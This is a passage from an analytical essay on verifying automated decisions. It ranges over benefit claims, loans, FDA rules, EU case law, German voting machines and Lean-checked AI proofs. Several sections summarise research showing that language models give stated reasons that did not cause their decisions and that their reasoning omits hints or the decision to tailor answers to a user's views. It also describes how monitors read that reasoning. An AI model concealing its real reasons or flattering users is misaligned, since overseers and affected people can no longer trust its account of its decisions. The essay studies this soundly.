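| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
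|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The table supports this only weakly for one-sided explanations and doesn't support it for reasoning traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that measure, the group that saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41% to 44% for the others.

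People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments for and against, but they got only about seven more judgements right out of 100 than people who saw no explanation. Even the best groups were right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. So none of these explanations came close to letting people verify an answer.

People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they found it unhelpful, they were right in 67% of their judgements.

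### When the evidence stays in view

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations did not increase overreliance, or accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. The 208 participants each saw eight factual claims with an AI's verdict on each, and half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window.

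The control group used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% when participants saw explanations of the verdict and 32.1% when they saw explanations of uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant. Participants could reject a verdict by choosing to "do more research", so a rejection did not always mean they had found the error.

Most participants looked at the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. But explanations made participants read less. Those who received them opened all the documents 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% in the control group.

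These experiments most likely disagree because their readers had different things to check an explanation against. In Warren and colleagues' study, the explanations quoted documents that readers could open, and some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way. Irons and colleagues' readers had an explanation in place of the article, so they had nothing to check it against. Palod and colleagues' participants had only their school knowledge, which was rarely enough.

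These studies used different tasks and different people, so comparing them isn't conclusive. Warren and colleagues gave everyone the evidence, so we can't tell from their experiment what effect the explanations would have had without it. A better test would use the same set of claims for everyone and give some people the explanation, some the evidence, some both and some neither.

Seeing the evidence didn't solve the problem either, since people still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues had also removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants then took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. An officer who opens a payslip attached to a claim has the same difficulty if she can't tell where the payslip came from.

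### Clinical software in the United States

US law uses a similar idea to decide which medical software the government regulates. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is that the software is meant to let professionals "independently review the basis for such recommendations" so that they do not rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient. Software that fails this condition is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

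The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version issued three weeks earlier. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the software should give professionals relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown.

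These disclosures support different kinds of checks. Suppose that software recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys are working poorly. A validation study of 5,000 patients helps the doctor estimate how often such advice is right. To check the advice for this patient, she needs the blood test and the dosing guideline. If the software reports that the blood test is missing, she knows to order it.

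According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), the FDA says software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, but it hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA's position is reasonable, since a doctor who has two minutes to decide can't check a rationale that takes ten. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to another article in the National Law Review.

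However, the condition is weaker than verification. A doctor can review the basis for a prediction that a patient will recover and still have no way to know whether the prediction is true. The condition also depends on whether the software is intended to make this review possible, not on whether the doctor does it. The exemption covers only software that advises a professional, so it doesn't permit automating the decision itself.

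### When reading a rationale counts as verification

Reading a rationale verifies a decision if the reader confirms the claims the decision depends on without relying on the system's word, and if those claims settle the decision under the stated standard, so that no fact missing from the rationale could reverse it. The reader therefore needs access to the evidence, the knowledge to interpret it, and time to examine it before relying on the decision. One way to apply these conditions is to suppose that the decision is wrong and ask what the reader would have noticed.

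The rationale "Income below the limit" fails because it would read the same if somebody had swapped two digits on Ruth's form. A better rationale for the $140 would be: "Payroll return for March: $1,450. Limit for a household of two: $1,800. 40% of the $350 difference is $140." If the rationale linked to the return, an officer could check it in under a minute. If the return showed $1,540, she would see that the figures don't match and that this part of the award should be $104.

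Even then, her verification of the award would assume that the payroll return is complete and that two people live in the household. The agency could deal with missing income by narrowing the standard to payment according to recorded income and investigating undeclared income separately.

The rationale for the $150 is harder to repair. A heating bill would confirm that Ruth is in arrears, and her mother could confirm the payments for care, though an officer might give her mother's word less weight. But the rules don't define hardship, so an officer could confirm every fact and still not know whether the award is right. If the scheme's guidance said that a household two months behind on its heating is in hardship, the bill would be a certificate. Without such a rule, the officer has to weigh the circumstances. Arguments for and against the award might help her do that, but they wouldn't verify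 the answer.

If the software refused Ruth the $150, its rationale might be "No evidence of hardship in the documents supplied; income close to the limit." The statement about her income could be accurate even if the software had missed a letter about the heating arrears. The rationale wouldn't mention the letter, so the officer would have to read the whole file to find it.

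## Whether the stated reasons produced the decision

Suppose Samir, who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,720 of it towards his debts, applies for a loan. The lender's rule is to refuse anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income. Its software refuses him and gives the reason "Repayments are 43% of income; the limit is 40%." Samir can check this against his payslip and bank statement, and it is correct.

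An engineer then runs the application twice more. With the repayments cut to $1,200, or 30% of income, the software still rejects it. With the repayments back at $1,720 and the name changed from Samir to Simon, the software approves it. So the stated reason was true and was enough to justify a refusal under the lender's rules, but it didn't cause the refusal.

Whether the refusal was right depends on the standard. Under the 40% rule, it was right to refuse Samir, and it would be a mistake to approve Simon. If the standard also forbids treating applicants differently because of their ethnicity, the refusal was wrong, but no one could tell that from Samir's file alone.

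It matters whether the stated reasons produced the decision when the standard forbids certain factors from influencing it, or when someone wants to use the reasons to predict another decision or prepare an appeal. It doesn't matter when the rationale is enough on its own to prove the decision correct, like the calculation behind Ruth's $140.

### Forbidden grounds

The engineer's method also works on a large scale. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated it for models that decide on job candidates, loans and university applicants. One language model reads a few applications and proposes facts that might sway the decision, such as religion or a formal tone. For each fact, software then writes two versions of each application, which are supposed to differ only in that fact, and the model under test decides both.

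A single changed decision could be due to chance. But if the fact has no influence, changes in either direction should be about equally common, so a large imbalance shows that the fact influences the decision. The last step is to check whether the model cited the fact as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues call an influence unverbalized if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

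The study covered seven models from 2025. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

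All the unverbalized gender effects in the study favoured women, and all the ethnic ones favoured minorities, although the direction may partly reflect other differences between the applications. Some models do mention an applicant's gender or ethnicity. Grok 4.1 Fast often did, and in one case it called an applicant's background "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A reader can't tell from that statement alone whether the background affected the decision.

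When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85% of the hidden biases. It can find only the influences that someone thinks to propose, and the researchers had to drop 42% of the proposals because the rewriting also changed something else. A re-run can also miss a cause in a particular case. If either Samir's debts or his name would have been enough for the software to refuse him, changing only his name would make no difference.

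### Predicting the next case

People often read a reason to learn what the software will do with a similar file. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a measure on this idea. An AI predictor sees a model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a second case that differs in at most two facts. It does this without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is

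(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 30% of its errors, and the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped the predictor more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So the explanations contain information about how the model decides.

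But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men.

Explanations can do well on this measure and still omit a forbidden ground for the decision. An influence of 3.7 percentage points changes so few decisions that a predictor unaware of it would lose little accuracy. This may be why Mayne and colleagues found, in an income-prediction task, that explanations were no more misleading when the two cases differed in sex or race. All the predictors were AI models, and people may gain more or less from the explanations than these models did.

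### Reasons that an appeal can answer

If Samir believes the stated reason, he might spend a year paying off debts, apply again and be refused again. A person can answer a reason in an appeal only if changing the facts behind it could change the decision.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether the reasons small open models gave for their decisions had produced them. The models chose among short profiles and explained why they had rejected one of the others. One model's stated reason for rejecting a film was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead didn't change its choice.

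The results were mixed. In the first of three designs, when only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the edited profile, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The difference was not statistically significant with different models, or with six options instead of four. Irrelevant sentences also had more effect on the option the model had criticised than on one it hadn't mentioned, so some of the effect may come from drawing attention to that option. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

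The reverse test removes a fact that the model cited. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports such a test on medical questions. It found that 19.2% of the symptoms the models cited had driven the answer. Anatomy had the highest figure of any category named, at 31.8%. These figures may be too low. If any two of three symptoms are enough for a diagnosis, removing one doesn't change the answer, even though all three are good reasons.

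### The refused phone contract

The main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, was whether a company's explanation must match the decision it made. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more.

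In 2019, the Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic behind the automated decision, or at least a sufficient explanation of why it couldn't. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it gave her no further information after the ruling. The City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again.

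The second court noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK didn't fit the outcome. The score indicated very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford even €10 a month. Even an accurate explanation of that score would not have explained the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if it lets a person determine whether the decision was based on it.

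The Court of Justice ruled that CK is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used so that she can effectively contest the decision. A complex formula alone is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. If that court confirms the mismatch, CK can obtain the profile that the operator used and an explanation of why it differs from the score she saw.

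The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal duty. A lender that gave Samir the 43% figure would breach that duty, even though the figure is true and the lender's rules allow a refusal on that ground. But the Court of Justice did not adopt the Vienna court's stricter test, under which CK herself could check that the explanation was faithful. She can verify that her data are correct, using her separate right to a copy of them, and she can see whether the profile fits the refusal, but she largely has to trust the company's account of the rest.

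A what-if statement is easier to test than most explanations. If the lender told Samir that repayments of 30% would have got him the loan, the engineer's first re-run would prove it wrong. But a what-if statement can be true and still leave out a cause. Another lender's software might refuse only people who have both a foreign-sounding name and repayments above 40%. Lower repayments would have changed the result for anyone it refused, but so would a different name.

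A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria can't keep its general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority with both the formula and the explanation could check whether they match, and the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work. But the judgment only requires the authority to balance interests, not to re-run the decision. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice left the outcome of CK's own case to the Vienna court.

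### What AI reasoning leaves out

When a language model makes the decision, the obvious place to look for the procedure "actually applied" is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Researchers usually test whether this text is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

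In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on which hint was used.

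| What the hint said | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier experiment. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a judge that applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same answers gave 82.6% overall, and 98.9% instead of 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. A comparison between two models therefore means little unless both were given the same hints and scored by the same judge.

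An officer or applicant may see only the final answer, which usually won't reveal that a hint influenced it. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they know. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked them only to select an answer, so they had no particular reason to mention the hint.

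More recent models show a similar pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The researchers asked the models for opinions on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's own views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call the model had apparently made. The researchers then measured how often, when an answer matched the user's views, the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

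All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. That first difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, leaving no decision to record, so the rates probably overstate how often models left a decision out. If evidence from a tool also influenced the answers less, coincidence would explain part of the difference.

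Gema and colleagues also calculated the share of all answers that followed the user's views without recording the decision. For every model, this share was higher when the evidence came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

This matters for software like that in Ruth's case, which would read payroll returns and letters through tools. If a remark in a letter from her landlord swayed the software, its reasoning might be less likely to show that influence than if Ruth had written the same remark on her form.

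### Unfaithful reasoning as evidence

Reasoning that leaves something out can still be useful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to disclose every critical cause. The AI evaluation organisation METR argues that oversight can work with less disclosure. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR gave models mathematics problems that they had never solved unaided, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue.

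Some clues were too complicated for the models to use without writing out their working. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the reasoning may have shown neither the main steps nor any mention of the clue. A model might falsely say it saw the numbers in a dream, but the reader can still follow the calculation. METR also had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases and raised false alarms in 3.8% of honest runs.

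As with the "high risk" flags for defendants, most of this detector's alarms would be false if the misconduct were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 of the other 9,900.

The detector also caught 99% of the simplest clues, which needed no working. It probably helped that a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a real solution. A detector would find nothing suspicious in the text of Samir's refusal, because an honest model would also write that his repayments are 43% of his income and the limit is 40%. METR's results are therefore good evidence that people can monitor reasoning for complicated schemes, but much weaker evidence that they can find a prejudice about names.

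The later experiment by Gema and colleagues supports this distinction. They had two AI monitors look for answers that followed the user's views. For the newer monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, access to the reasoning made a detectable difference only when those views appeared in the user's message, not when they came from a tool.

### People's reasons

People also give reasons after the fact. An officer who dislikes Ruth may look for a gap in her papers, find one, and sincerely believe that it was the reason for the decision. An unfaithful rationale from the software is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer the officer.

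Software is easier to test in this respect. An engineer can run Samir's file a thousand times with different names, but a loan officer who sees the same file twice will probably remember it. To test officers, a lender would have to give matched files to different people and compare the averages. That could show that the office discriminates, but it would rarely show what caused a particular refusal. Bias in software affects every similar applicant, but the ease of testing partly makes up for this, provided that somebody actually runs the test.

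Ruth's agency could run this test in seconds. Whenever the software recommends refusing the $150, the agency could rerun the claim several times with a different name and postcode. If the recommendation changes consistently, the officer knows the stated reason is not the whole explanation, and the agency should look for other claims with the same problem. If it stays the same, the officer still has to decide whether Ruth is in hardship.

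## Who must be able to do the checking

Whether Ruth's award is verifiable depends on who is supposed to verify it. Her agency can rerun her claim under another name in seconds, but Ruth can't, because she doesn't have the software. Her neighbours don't have it either, and they have no right to see her payslips.

| Checker | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator (Ruth's agency) | Has the software and every file | May save money by overlooking errors, as in Robodebt |
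| An independent expert | Can read and test the program | Needs permission to see it |
| A regulator or auditor | Can demand access and compare thousands of cases | Has limited staff, and people must trust it |
| The affected person | Knows the facts and has a reason to object | Sees one case and may lack the expertise |
| Anyone | Doesn't have to trust another checker | Can use only public information |

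In the Austrian phone contract case, EU law gave part of the checking to officials, because only an authority or a court was guaranteed to see the company's trade secrets. The German constitution requires that anyone be able to check an election.

### Votes that existed only in memory

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Two voters challenged the use of these machines, and on 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it had been unconstitutional (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2009).

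A voter pressed keys on a panel laid out like the ballot paper, and a small display showed the choices. The machine stored the vote only on a removable memory cassette. A control unit on the officials' table added one to the count of voters. After the polls closed, the machine counted the votes in its memory and could print the totals.

Officials could compare the machine's total with the number of people who had voted, which would reveal a missing vote but not an altered one. Suppose 520 people vote for party A and 480 for party B, and the software moves one in 20 of A's votes to B. The machine reports 494 to 506, which still adds up to 1,000. The Bundestag had argued that officials could print every stored vote as a ballot paper and count the printouts by hand. But they would get 494 to 506 again, because the printouts come from the same memory.

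The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Neither voters nor polling officials could do this with the Nedap machines.

The national metrology institute had tested sample machines, the interior ministry had approved the models, and the manufacturer or the local authority had to confirm before the election that each machine worked. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's business secrets. The court ruled that no combination of such tests and other security measures can make up for citizens' inability to check the vote themselves.

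According to the court, publishing the reports or the source code wouldn't have helped much either, because only specialists could evaluate them and they concern a stage long before the vote. The second reason is especially strong, since a published program doesn't show which program is running on election day. The machines could display a checksum, a string of characters calculated from the software to identify it. But the installed software calculated the checksum, so one of the complainants objected that a doctored program could display the expected string.

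The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that someone with brief training could swap a memory chip in a very similar Dutch model in under five minutes. The court didn't decide whether the German machines met the technical standards, and its ruling would apply equally to a machine that had never miscounted a vote.

The court let the election result stand. There was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with, so the court considered the possible effect on the make-up of parliament marginal at most. It gave more weight to preserving the elected parliament than to the breach, which it noted was unintentional and happened while the law was unclear. One complainant had argued that the machines made it impossible to prove manipulation. This is a fair point, but if it were enough to annul a result, every seat that depended on the machines would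 have been in doubt without any evidence of a wrong count.

The court would accept a machine that also prints each vote on paper, lets the voter check it before casting the vote, and keeps the paper for a recount. The court would also accept paper ballots counted by a scanner. The ministry had objected that people can tamper with paper too, and that the machine itself would print the record. But if the software printed the wrong party, any voter who looked at the slip could notice. If it printed the right party and stored the wrong one, a recount would find 520 slips for A. The safeguard depends on voters looking at the slips and somebody counting them.

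NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* reports that voters found the machines easy to use and administrators managed with fewer staff. The court's judgment nevertheless ended electronic voting in Germany in practice, and NDI reports no later move to adopt machines that meet its requirements.

### The court's argument

The reasoning has five premises:

1. In a parliamentary democracy, an election is the act by which the people hand state power to their representatives.
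2. This gives parliament legitimacy only if voters can satisfy themselves that the election was lawful. The officials' duty to run it properly is not enough.
3. Elections concern all citizens, so each citizen must be able to check the central steps without technical training.
4. People can't see from outside whether voting software works correctly, and a single fault or act of tampering may affect every machine.
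5. No other constitutional interest justifies giving up the check.

It follows that the state may not use machines that leave only an electronic record of the votes.

The requirement that citizens need no training to do the checking is the easiest to dispute. Each party could send its own programmer to inspect the machines, and rivals would have a strong reason to expose fraud. Citizens at a paper count also rely on other people, because nobody can watch every polling station. However, a citizen who trusts none of the parties or their experts can still follow a paper count at any polling station, whereas they could learn nothing by watching a Nedap machine.

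The court allows exceptions to public checking. District officials may prepare the results out of public view, and postal voting is lawful because it helps more people take part, even though the public can't observe those votes being cast. The court found no comparable reason to exempt voting machines. Voters can check their own ballots without giving up secrecy, and the constitution doesn't require a result on election night.

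The concern about software applies just as strongly outside elections, but the argument about legitimacy doesn't carry over so easily. An election helps determine who will control the ministries that test the machines, so relying on those ministries to vouch for the election is partly circular. An auditor's authority, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether Ruth gets $290 or $254. Opening her file to everyone would also expose her income and her mother's need for care.

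A weaker version of the argument applies to public draws. Suppose a town has 500 applicants for 200 school places and lets software pick the winners at random. A rejected family can't tell a fair draw from a rigged one. The town could instead publish a numbered list of applicants, draw one number from a drum at a public meeting, and give places to 200 children in order from that number, returning to the top of the list if necessary. Every child would have a 40% chance, and any parent could check the result by hand. Less is at stake than parliament's legitimacy, but the town has little excuse for a secret draw when a check that anyone can do takes almost no money or effort.

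### Proofs that nobody has read in full

Mathematicians now accept some results that hardly anyone can follow. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as millions of lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admitted not having mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. A day after the release, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

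Lean divides the work between two programs, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. A large program translates the author's shorthand into a minimal logical language, and a small one, the kernel, checks every step in that language. People have to trust only the kernel's small amount of code, because the kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, even if the AI that wrote the proof or the program that translated it made a mistake.

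The kernel can have bugs too, and Lean's has had some. Programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers on the Riemann proof. Two of them have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Another took 28 minutes to check the proof using 80 threads.

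In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years checking the proof and were "99% certain" it was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, and the project finished in 2014. A small program can check proofs of this size better than a panel of experts can, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it again.

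Lean would still fail the German court's test, because a citizen without training would have to trust the program. It also couldn't have shown that the Nedap machines recorded votes correctly. A Lean file contains everything the kernel needs and people can check it repeatedly, whereas a vote happens once, in secret, and leaves only the record that the machine makes. A formal proof that the counting software adds correctly would show that 494 and 506 are the right totals for the stored votes, even though 520 people had voted for A.

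People can check some AI results without a proof checker. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions are reversible, fits into a single social media post. Other mathematicians could confirm it by calculating one determinant and checking that different inputs give the same output.

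### What still needs a reader

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has proposed four questions about any "Lean-verified" proof, which Xataka lists:

- Is the formal statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can do most of the work on the last three, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof used a one-line definition already in Mathlib, which Alpöge hadn't written.

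Other results require people to read more. Of OpenAI's 372 results from October 2026, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers, all from the group without Lean proofs (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). That fits the idea that Lean's kernel catches errors, though three papers are too few to show much.

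Tools can reduce what a person has to read. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the corresponding assumption in the paper, and marks those that the paper leaves implicit. For a paper with about 26,000 lines of Lean code, the author can confirm the assumptions one by one without reading the formal proofs.

Mathematicians who want to build on a paper also need to know whether its written argument is sound. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem came with a paper and a Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Anders Hansen, one of the researchers, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But anyone who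 uses the paper's stronger lemma relies on an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

### When correctness is not enough

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polytopes, which are solids with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. Hirsch asked whether the diameter is ever greater than n − d, the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so n − d is 3, and its diameter is also 3. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that exceeds this limit by about 5%. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d always limits the diameter.

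The question matters for the simplex method, which solves optimisation problems by moving along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner. If even the shortest route can be extremely long, no version of the method can always be fast.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts believed the result without having looked at the proof, because it had a Lean certificate. The certificate doesn't show how much the result matters, and Huiberts explained that it has little practical relevance. The smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions, according to an AI that Huiberts consulted, and practical simplex programs don't keep strictly to the corners of the polytope anyway.

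Kalai, who ran an open collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that a colleague was planning an online seminar on this and related results. This suggests that specialists still want to understand a theorem they already believe, but it is modest evidence, because mathematicians hold seminars on most topics.

A new rule at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, is better evidence. For its 2027 meeting, STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and that the committee doesn't want speakers who can't answer basic questions. Reviewers still judge the paper rather than the video, and the paper must contain proofs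 that let readers verify its main claims, so the conference asks for understanding in addition to correctness.

The committee describes its rules as experiments, and the video is a weak test. An author could read a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. The rule may not have deterred many authors. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC lists 1,665.

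The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports on an October lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao gave a broader reason for wanting understanding, arguing that solving problems is only a means to wider ends. Benefit awards are different, because Ruth's $140 only has to be correct. But her agency still needs staff who understand the whole program, because they have to change it when the law changes.

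### Does public checking rule out accurate systems?

If people could use only systems that anyone can check, they would have to give up some very accurate ones. In medicine, that is reason enough to reject such a rule. Most patients couldn't tell whether software had read a scan correctly, but patients could die if it were banned for that reason. Independent researchers can measure the software's error rate, and patients can rely on their results, as they do with drugs.

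The objection is weaker for elections. Supporters said that the Nedap voting machines almost eliminated counting errors and accidentally invalid votes. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that preventing such errors serves the equality of voters, but replied that machines with a separate record can prevent them too. It also pointed out that a voter could still press the "invalid" key, thinking it would correct a mistake. Germany lost these benefits because it gave up the machines without adopting ones that keep a paper record, which the judgment expressly allows.

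The error rate alone also isn't enough to decide which method is better. Suppose two parties compete for two million votes, and each method credits 0.2% of them, or 4,000, to the wrong party. If hand counters are equally likely to err in either direction, their mistakes mostly cancel out and change the gap by about 100 votes on average. If faulty software moves all 4,000 votes from one party to the other, the gap changes by 8,000. Hand counters may favour one party, which is a good reason to let its rivals watch the count.

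Somebody also has to establish that a system is accurate. If only the manufacturer and the ministry can test a voting machine, people who distrust both have no good reason to believe the results. A system's accuracy is therefore a strong argument against public checking only if the people affected have reason to trust whoever measured it.

### Matching the checker to the decision

An operator's own checks are enough when the operator alone suffers the consequences of its errors. For example, a shop that lets software order its stock doesn't need a regulator to check the orders, because the shop itself loses money on unsold goods. When errors would harm other people, someone independent of the operator must be able to check the decisions, and who that should be depends on the decision.

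| Decision | Who must be able to check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | Anyone | Voters shouldn't have to trust the people in power |
| Benefits, tax and credit | The affected person and an auditor | One knows the facts of the case, and the other can find patterns across cases |
| Diagnosis and prescribing | Independent medical experts | Patients usually lack the knowledge |
| Mathematical proofs | Anyone who can run a proof checker, and a specialist | The program checks the steps, and the specialist checks the statement |

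For Ruth's claim, the agency should therefore show her the payroll figure and the calculation, so that she can spot the swapped digits herself. An auditor should have access to the program and all the files. The public should be able to read the rules and the error rates, but not her payslips.

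## Decisions for which a person is required

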